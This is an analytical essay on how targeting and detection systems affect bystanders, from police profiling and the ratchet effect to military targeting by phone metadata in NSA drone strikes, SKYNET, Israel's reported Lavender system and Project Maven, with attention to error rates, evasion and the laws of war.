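Suppose police carry out 50,000 random searches a year in a population of one million, of whom 100,000 belong to the group they decide to profile. They start by searching 5% of each group, then shift 10,000 of those searches from everyone else to the profiled group. The offending rate in that group falls from 6% to 5%, while the rate among everyone else rises from 3% to 3.2%. Assume that a search always reveals whether a person is an offender.

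| | Before profiling | After profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders in the profiled group | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Offenders among everyone else | 27,000 | 28,800 |
| All offenders | 33,000 | 33,800 |
| Offenders found by searches | 1,650 | 1,870 |
| Innocent people searched in the profiled group | 4,700 | 14,250 |
| Innocent people searched among everyone else | 43,650 | 33,880 |

The profiled group has 1,000 fewer offenders, but the rest of the population has 1,800 more, a net increase of 800. The police still find 220 more offenders than before, so the policy looks like a success. They would even have a reason to search the profiled group more, because 5% of searches there succeed, compared with 3.2% elsewhere.

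The number of innocent people searched barely changes overall, but it triples in the profiled group. Almost all of that increase comes from the decision to profile the group rather than from adaptation. If nobody had changed their behaviour, the police would have searched 14,100 innocent members of the group instead of 14,250.

Profiling also distorts the records. In this example, the profiled group's share of all offenders falls from 18% to 15%, but its share of the offenders whom police catch rises from 18% to 40%. Anyone who used those records to plan next year's searches would conclude that the group needed even more attention. When profiling increases a group's share of the people caught and punished, Harcourt calls it a *ratchet effect*. This resembles the feedback in Oakland, except that here offending in the targeted group falls.

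The result depends on the 0.2 points, because profiling would reduce crime in this example if offending among everyone else rose by less than about 0.11 points. *Minority Report* (2011), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, reasonably guesses that groups with higher offending rates respond less to punishment, since people who offend despite the risks may have fewer alternatives. But it also notes that nobody knows how the groups compare, and Harcourt's book says that the data on police searches don't measure elasticity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the argument works as a proof within Harcourt's model but agrees that the real elasticities are unknown. Peter Moskos, who also reviewed the book, finds the argument more intriguing in theory than in practice.

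Yoram Margalioth replied in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) that profiling is always efficient if the police do it properly. This only partly contradicts Harcourt, because police who wanted to minimise crime would search the people whom searches deter most, and those people might not belong to the group that offends most. Harcourt's argument is strongest against police who try to find as many offenders as they can. Neither argument includes the lost time and dignity of the innocent people searched, which could outweigh a small reduction in crime.

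Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss showed in 2002 that terrorists could defeat airport passenger profiling by sending members on harmless flights and then choosing attackers only from those the system hadn't flagged.

### Crime prediction in 2026

Some newer systems draw on far more than crime records. Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that secretive US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Unlike residents of a flagged square, who can see the patrols, these drivers may not know that a bank transaction contributed to the stop.

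In January 2026 the British government announced plans to invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a programme to spread AI across all 43 police forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that police are also developing tools with the American company Palantir to analyse mobile phone data, and plan to share much more intelligence between forces. Sharing could help forces follow offenders who move between areas, but it could also spread one force's mistaken suspicion of somebody to the others, much as Thailand's proposed blacklist would spread a bank's mistake.

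Campaigners have focused on the tools that forecast crime. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* (2026) announced that a coalition of digital, racial and migrant justice groups would hold public meetings in London, Manchester and Bristol that autumn. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil liberties organisation Liberty, calls predictive policing algorithms discriminatory. It asks for independent tests before police use any AI system on the public, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, and a right to know about and challenge decisions that AI has influenced.

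Police could run such a test much as Los Angeles did, by choosing at random each day between the software's map and an analyst's. To measure the effect on innocent people, they would also need to record every stop and search, including those in which officers find nothing.

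## Military targeting of fighters who live among civilians

In many recent wars, fighters have worn no uniforms and lived among civilians, so militaries have looked for them through phone records, contacts and movements. The military is the operator, the fighters are the adversaries, and the civilians around them are the bystanders. An air force can't reverse a mistaken strike the way police can release someone they searched by mistake. Some civilians die because a detector misclassifies them as fighters, and others die because they are near a fighter it identified correctly. The deaths in the second group aren't false positives, and they depend on how many civilians the military is willing to kill to hit its target.

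### From phone records to a strike

A mobile phone reveals its approximate location when it connects to a tower, and the network records who called whom and when. These records are called *metadata* because they describe a call without including what was said. A military can use a phone to find someone it has already identified. It can also look for unknown fighters by scoring a whole population on how closely each person's records resemble those of known fighters.

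According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Israel probably scores people in Gaza using *positive unlabeled learning*. The software takes a list of suspected fighters and the unlabeled records of everybody else, finds what the people on the list have in common, and looks for the same characteristics among the rest. Unlike a spam filter, which learns from messages that somebody has marked as legitimate, it has no confirmed civilians to learn from. If a resident gets a high score, nobody can tell from the data whether the software has found a hidden fighter or made a mistake.

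Somebody then has to choose a target, locate it and approve the strike. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, divides the process into six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. Separate AI programs can contribute at each stage, so an error in an old database can pass through several programs before a person sees the result.

### Drone strikes on SIM cards

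In the 2000s the United States began using drones to kill suspected militants in several countries. Zelin (2012), in *Dodging the Drones*, estimated that the strikes had killed between 1,800 and 3,100 people in Pakistan alone.

The Intercept (2014) described how the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, located drone targets by tracking their phones. Its main source was an anonymous former drone operator who had worked with the NSA, and leaked NSA documents supported parts of his account. The agency tracked a suspect's handset or SIM card, the chip that links a phone to its number. Equipment on the drone imitated a phone tower so that the suspect's phone would connect to it. The equipment could locate the phone to within 30 feet but could not identify the person holding it.

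The former operator was sure that this method had killed innocent people as well as terrorists and people who helped plant roadside bombs. He estimated that phone tracking had led to almost 90% of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan.

Fighters noticed that strikes were targeting SIM cards. Some had as many as 16 cards linked to their names. Some Taliban leaders went to meetings, put all their cards in a bag, mixed them up and left with whichever card they drew. If ten people do this, each has a one in ten chance of getting their own card back, so a strike on a leader's card will probably kill somebody else from the meeting.

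This is one of the best-documented cases of adaptation to a targeting system, but it is weaker evidence of harm to bystanders than it seems. Taliban leaders distributed the SIM cards among their own units, so the person who died in a leader's place would usually have been another fighter. Families were in danger because people lent their phones to friends, spouses and children. According to the former operator, they lent them because they didn't know anyone was tracking the phones. Lending a phone was ordinary behaviour, and it would have exposed their relatives even if no leader had swapped a card.

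As a safeguard, the military required at least two sources of intelligence before a strike. But the former operator said both often came from the NSA, especially in places like Yemen, where the United States had few informants. If both sources track the same phone, the second adds little protection against striking the wrong person carrying it. A White House spokeswoman told The Intercept that the government drew on a variety of sources and never relied on a single piece of information. Neither account describes the military becoming stricter or more lenient because of the card swapping.

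### SKYNET and the al-Qaeda couriers

In 2015 The Intercept published NSA slides about SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone metadata for al-Qaeda couriers. The slides listed frequent changes of SIM card or handset as a sign of a courier, along with using a phone only to receive calls. Both are sensible precautions against surveillance, but a courier who took them would have made himself more conspicuous to the program, as would anybody who swapped SIM cards to get cheaper calls.

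This resembles the spam filter that learned to treat the word "meeting" as a sign of spam, except that the slides don't show that the NSA added the feature after couriers changed their habits. They do show how legitimate work can give someone a high score. The slides list Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, among the likely couriers. He denied belonging to any militant group, and he travelled to meet militants because he interviewed them.

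The argument over SKYNET's accuracy began in 2016, when Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup wrote in Ars Technica that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The NSA's slides gave a false-positive rate of 0.18% at a threshold that missed half of the couriers, and 0.008% for an improved version. Applied to 55 million phone users, those rates would wrongly flag about 99,000 and 4,400 people. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, also criticised how the NSA tested the program. It had only seven known couriers to learn from and test on. With so few, a measured miss rate of one half is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

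Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides showed a search for leads that analysts could investigate, and contained no evidence that anybody had died because of a score. Nobody has shown that any strike was based on SKYNET's output, so the false-positive rates indicate how many people the program might have brought under suspicion, but not how many died because of it.

### Fighters who stopped moving

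In Pakistan, adaptation may have protected many bystanders. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) used records of attack locations to compare insurgent violence before and during the drone program. In the year before the program, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. The program was associated with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month.

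The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the drop. Mir and Moore concluded that much of it came from fighters' fear of being targeted. Fighters moved and communicated less to avoid being targeted, and they trusted each other less, which made attacks harder to organise. In the theory of strategic classification, a disguise burdens adversaries but leaves them as dangerous as before, whereas these fighters could hide only by doing less of what made them dangerous.

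Mir and Moore's estimates cover only insurgent violence, so they can't show whether the lives saved outnumbered the civilians killed by drones. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that other studies have reached mixed conclusions on whether strikes weaken militants or merely disperse the violence. It also reports that drone strikes caused large surges in phone communication among people living nearby. These surges matter for any detector that looks for unusual call patterns, because the military's own strikes change the call records of civilians as well as fighters.

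The number of civilians killed depended heavily on the rules for approving strikes. In May 2013 President Obama announced that strikes would require "near-certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. *Double Standards* (2021) found a sharp break in casualties in Pakistan about two years before the announcement, and interviews with senior officials supported the earlier date for the rule's effect. Fighters had become harder to track by then. Brandon Bryant, who operated drone sensors for the US Air Force until 2011, told The Intercept that they had become much more careful with their phones. The effect of the stricter rule suggests that evasion does not always lead to more civilian deaths.

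### Lavender's reported errors

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military then used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected fighters. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the military disputes much of what they said.

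According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers set the threshold for treating someone as a target. In earlier wars, they had built a case against each senior commander by hand, but now the military also wanted to attack junior fighters and had no list of them.

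About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets and judged 90% of them correct. The officers said they were then allowed to adopt its lists without reviewing the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, to make sure the target was a man. This check would reveal the error if a woman were carrying a fighter's phone, but not if his brother were carrying it.

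The 10% error rate is the share of flagged people who were marked by mistake, not the share of all civilians. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, so the same rate would imply about 3,700 mistakes, or roughly 0.2% of Gaza's 2.3 million people. If the sample behind the rate contained 300 names, chance alone could put the number of mistakes between about 2,400 and 5,000. Even that range may be too low, because the list reached 37,000 only when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and a lower threshold usually brings in more bystanders per fighter. These figures count people marked, and nobody has published how many of those marked by mistake were killed.

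The officers described several types of mistake:

| Who Lavender wrongly marked | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| Police and civil defence workers | Their communications resembled those of fighters, and the training data included some of them |
| Relatives of fighters | They were in contact with fighters |
| People with the same name and nickname as a fighter | The system confused two identities |
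| People using a fighter's former phone | The system treated the phone as the person |

The problem with police and civil defence workers began with Lavender's training data. A source who had worked with the data science team objected that the team had trained the system on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't regard as militants. The system could then learn to treat civilians' calling patterns as suspicious.

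A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said most of the mistakes involved phones. A target might have given his phone to his son, an older brother or a stranger. Some fighters may have done this to avoid being tracked, but B. didn't say so. People in Gaza were also changing phones constantly because they had lost them or passed them on when families were separated.

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests another way adaptation could affect civilians. It describes a machine much like Lavender and mentions frequent changes of phone or address among the features that could raise a person's score. Fighters have an obvious reason to change both, as does everyone else in a war. Human Rights Watch notes that people may change numbers or devices in an emergency, and that the Israeli military had ordered more than a million residents of northern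 Gaza to leave their homes. If Lavender used these features, evasion by fighters could have made displaced civilians look more suspicious. Nobody outside the military knows which features it used or how heavily it weighted them.

The officers say they lowered the threshold because they had used up the names above it, an explanation that doesn't involve evasion either. B. said that commanders demanded more targets, and that on a day without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold." The system then began to return more police officers and civil defence workers. In the earlier example with two bell curves, by contrast, the operator lowered the threshold because disguised adversaries were getting through.

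### The military's denial and the evidence since

Israel's military, the IDF, denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the system in question was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said information systems only helped analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

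In its statement, the military also said it attacked only military targets and operatives, and investigated exceptional incidents. It said it assessed the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, using the information available beforehand, and never attacked when the expected harm was excessive. It also said it tried in various ways to reduce that harm, including through its choice of weapon. Most of its bombs were precision-guided, it said, and it used aircraft systems to aim the unguided ones accurately. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities, and of systematically using civilians as human shields. It rejected outright any suggestion of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its policy of treating members of organised armed groups as lawful targets hadn't changed during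 the war.

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) contains the same statement with an opening line calling some of the claims baseless and others a misunderstanding of the military's directives and international law.

The military's denial that it uses predictive AI is hard to reconcile with a public talk by one of its officers. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The military may mean that a score is only a lead until an analyst has confirmed it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) likewise describes Lavender as producing "algorithm-informed suppositions" about who belongs to Hamas. If so, the main disagreement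 is over whether analysts examined each case, as the military says they had to, or only listened for a man's voice.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully test the claims about Lavender without access to the systems, although it says the evidence suggests that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The 10% error rate comes from +972 Magazine's sources. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point uses that figure to conclude that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians, so it doesn't independently confirm the error rate.

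The officers' accounts also don't fully agree on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior fighters took place only in the first week or two of the war, while others said the military gave general approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks in. Another said the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks after that. Even if every officer told the truth about what he saw, the number of people who died because of a Lavender score remains unclear.

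### Civilian deaths that commanders accepted

One of the officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war they could kill up to 20 civilians along with each junior fighter. Another put the limit at 15. The military sometimes authorised killing more than 100 civilians along with a senior commander. B. said that the limit for junior fighters fell to five after a week, which made attacks very difficult because the military couldn't bomb a house while the whole family was at home. The limit then rose again.

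The evidence for these limits is stronger than the evidence for Lavender's error rate. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Kingsley (2024) reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership had authorized mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 people in each strike. According to Country News, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack but said that its forces had consistently acted lawfully. Airwars notes in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that the newspaper used its data to show the effect of the change, including 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

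A limit on civilian deaths works like a second threshold. The military uses the first to decide whom to treat as a fighter, and the limit to decide when to attack him. The table shows how each affects civilians. All the numbers are invented, and everyone killed alongside the target is a civilian.

| Policy | Strikes | Fighters killed | Civilians targeted by mistake | Civilians killed beside them | Civilians killed beside fighters | All civilians killed |
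|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of targets are mistakes, 5 others die per strike | 100 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 450 | 510 |
| No mistakes, 5 others die per strike | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 10% mistakes, 1 other dies per strike | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 110 |
| Lower threshold brings in more targets, 20% mistakes, 5 others die per strike | 150 | 120 | 30 | 150 | 600 | 780 |

If *e* is the share of targets who are really civilians and *c* is the average number of others killed, each strike kills *e* + *c* civilians on average. Since *e* can't exceed one, *c* makes up most of the total when strikes regularly hit houses full of people. In this example, a perfect detector would save 60 civilians, while waiting until the target was with only one other person would save 400. Waiting could also let some fighters escape, which the table doesn't account for.

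The officers said that the military chose to hit suspected fighters at home because its tracking systems could find them most easily there. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked person entered his family's house. The officers also said that the military used unguided bombs against junior targets because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. In its statement, the military said that it considered both operational and humanitarian factors when choosing munitions. If the officers are right, the military saved money and effort by putting more of the risk on the target's family and neighbours.

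American commanders fighting the Islamic State used a different limit. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said that they typically allowed no expected civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level enemy commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike that might kill 15 civilians. The limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30. These comparisons show that the operator chose the limit, but they don't show which limit was right, since the wars differed.

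### Human shields and the attacker's duties

Hamas adapted to Israeli air power in ways that endangered civilians. +972 Magazine's sources agreed with the military that Hamas had deliberately run tunnels under hospitals and schools, and that its fighters had used ambulances. One source said that senior commanders often hid in tunnels beneath civilian buildings, so bombing them was bound to kill civilians. In these cases, the fighters' efforts to avoid attack led directly to bystanders' deaths, even if the military had identified the commander correctly.

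The junior fighters at home are different, because several sources said the houses they attacked had no military activity. Fighters who sleep at home with their families aren't necessarily using them for protection, and the military attacked these men there because they were easier to find.

The main rules on targeting fighters who live among civilians are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the treaty's core rules on attacks binding on all states as customary law.

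*Distinction* requires each side to attack only fighters and military objects. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the treaty requires treating them as one. The law sets no threshold for a score, but resembling a fighter isn't the same as belonging to an armed group. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender's scores reverse this presumption by using patterns in surveillance data as grounds for suspicion.

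An attacker must take *precautions* before a strike. It must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. This puts some of the burden of telling fighters from civilians on the attacker, who may have to spend more time on each name, use a more expensive bomb or wait for a better moment. What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances, and one officer told +972 Magazine that in war there wasn't time to investigate every junior target. But the military partly chooses how many people to target, and a list of tens of thousands leaves less time for each one.

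*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike that kills civilians is therefore not automatically unlawful. The rule sets no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, and it applies to each attack. A limit of 20 civilian deaths could be compatible with it if officers weighed every strike separately and treated 20 as a maximum. The officers said they applied the limit to all junior fighters without weighing each strike this way, while the military says it assessed every target individually.

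The treaty also forbids both sides from using civilians to shield military targets, and requires defenders to avoid placing such targets in densely populated areas as far as they can. A group that stores rockets in a crowded district for lack of space may breach the second rule, but it breaches the first only if it uses the civilians' presence to try to prevent an attack.

The treaty explicitly keeps the attacker's duties in force, including the duty to take precautions, even if the defender breaks the ban. This is because the civilians haven't done anything wrong, and their lives shouldn't count for less when somebody else commits a crime against them. But if attackers had to call off every strike near civilians, armed groups could protect themselves completely by staying close to them, and would have a strong incentive to do so. The law therefore counts the civilians fully but still allows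 an attack if the military advantage is great enough. Some lawyers argue that people who volunteer as shields are taking part in the fighting, though others disagree. That argument wouldn't apply to children, or to residents who don't know about a tunnel under their building.

The law therefore holds the shielding party responsible for creating the danger but still requires the attacker to bear some of the burden of reducing it. Even when both sides meet their obligations, civilians may die in an attack that the law permits.

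### Maven in Somalia, Iraq and Iran

The United States has used AI in targeting since 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the leader of the Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The detection was apparently correct, but it didn't show who was in the vehicle. Barakat, a farm worker, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

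Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

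If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for the other 19.

Maven may have had little to do with either. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, which had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Lawfare, a site on national security law, reports that special forces in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that AI quickly made strikes safer for civilians, and much weaker evidence that AI made them more dangerous. It is not evidence about adaptation, because it doesn't show that fighters knew about Maven or changed their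 behaviour because of it.

According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), by 2026 the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, did much more besides searching video. It combined radar, satellite images and intercepted communications, ranked possible targets and suggested how to attack them. In the first 38 days of the war that began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, or about 340 a day.

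On the first day, an American missile strike destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives estimates of 150 to 175 deaths. The site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still showed it that way. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

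By September, Pentagon investigators were also blaming AI, according to American press reports relayed by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026). Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the war, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Lawfare argued that the real problem was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

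The school is a clear case of misidentification. The building had changed its use years earlier, and the operator's data hadn't been updated. Adaptation played no part, since nobody had disguised a base as a school. Better detection might not have helped, because the people approving the target lacked information that was already available.

None of these accounts of Maven describes fighters changing their behaviour to defeat it. The best-documented recent adaptation to phone tracking comes from Lebanon. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the armed group Hezbollah had banned mobile phones from the battlefield and gone back to pagers and couriers, because Israel was using phones to locate its fighters. Israel had secretly put explosives in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah bought, and detonated them on 17 September. Lebanon's health ministry counted two children among the first 12 people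 killed.

Pagers replaced phones as a proxy for a person and had the same weakness, because whoever detonated them couldn't see who was holding them. Adaptation changed how bystanders were harmed, but it is unclear whether it increased the harm, since Israel had also been killing civilians in strikes on fighters it located by phone.

### Strikes that leave no record of error

A military often can't find out whether it killed the right person, whereas a bank can ask a customer whether a payment was genuine and a benefits agency can reopen a claim. The former drone operator told The Intercept that after a strike, his colleagues knew the phone had been there but only assumed that its owner was an enemy. If they wrongly recorded the dead person as a fighter, the strike would look like a success in the figures, and an algorithm trained on those records would learn from the mistake as if it were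 correct.

The Pentagon rarely tells outsiders which strikes used AI, and may not always know itself. It admitted that strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official had said that Maven helped to identify the targets. But according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI was used.

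US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It counted at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026 up to the end of November (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Governments were discussing in November whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Bot Mutiny notes that it wouldn't cover systems like Maven, because the UN's definition requires one system both to select a target and to attack it.

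A military could measure much of this privately. It could have analysts investigate a random sample of the people a detector flags before attacking any of them, and repeat this whenever it changes the threshold. If fighters started passing on their phones, the share of mistakes involving second-hand phones should rise. According to +972 Magazine, Israel once checked a sample of several hundred names. The officers didn't mention checking another sample after they lowered the threshold.
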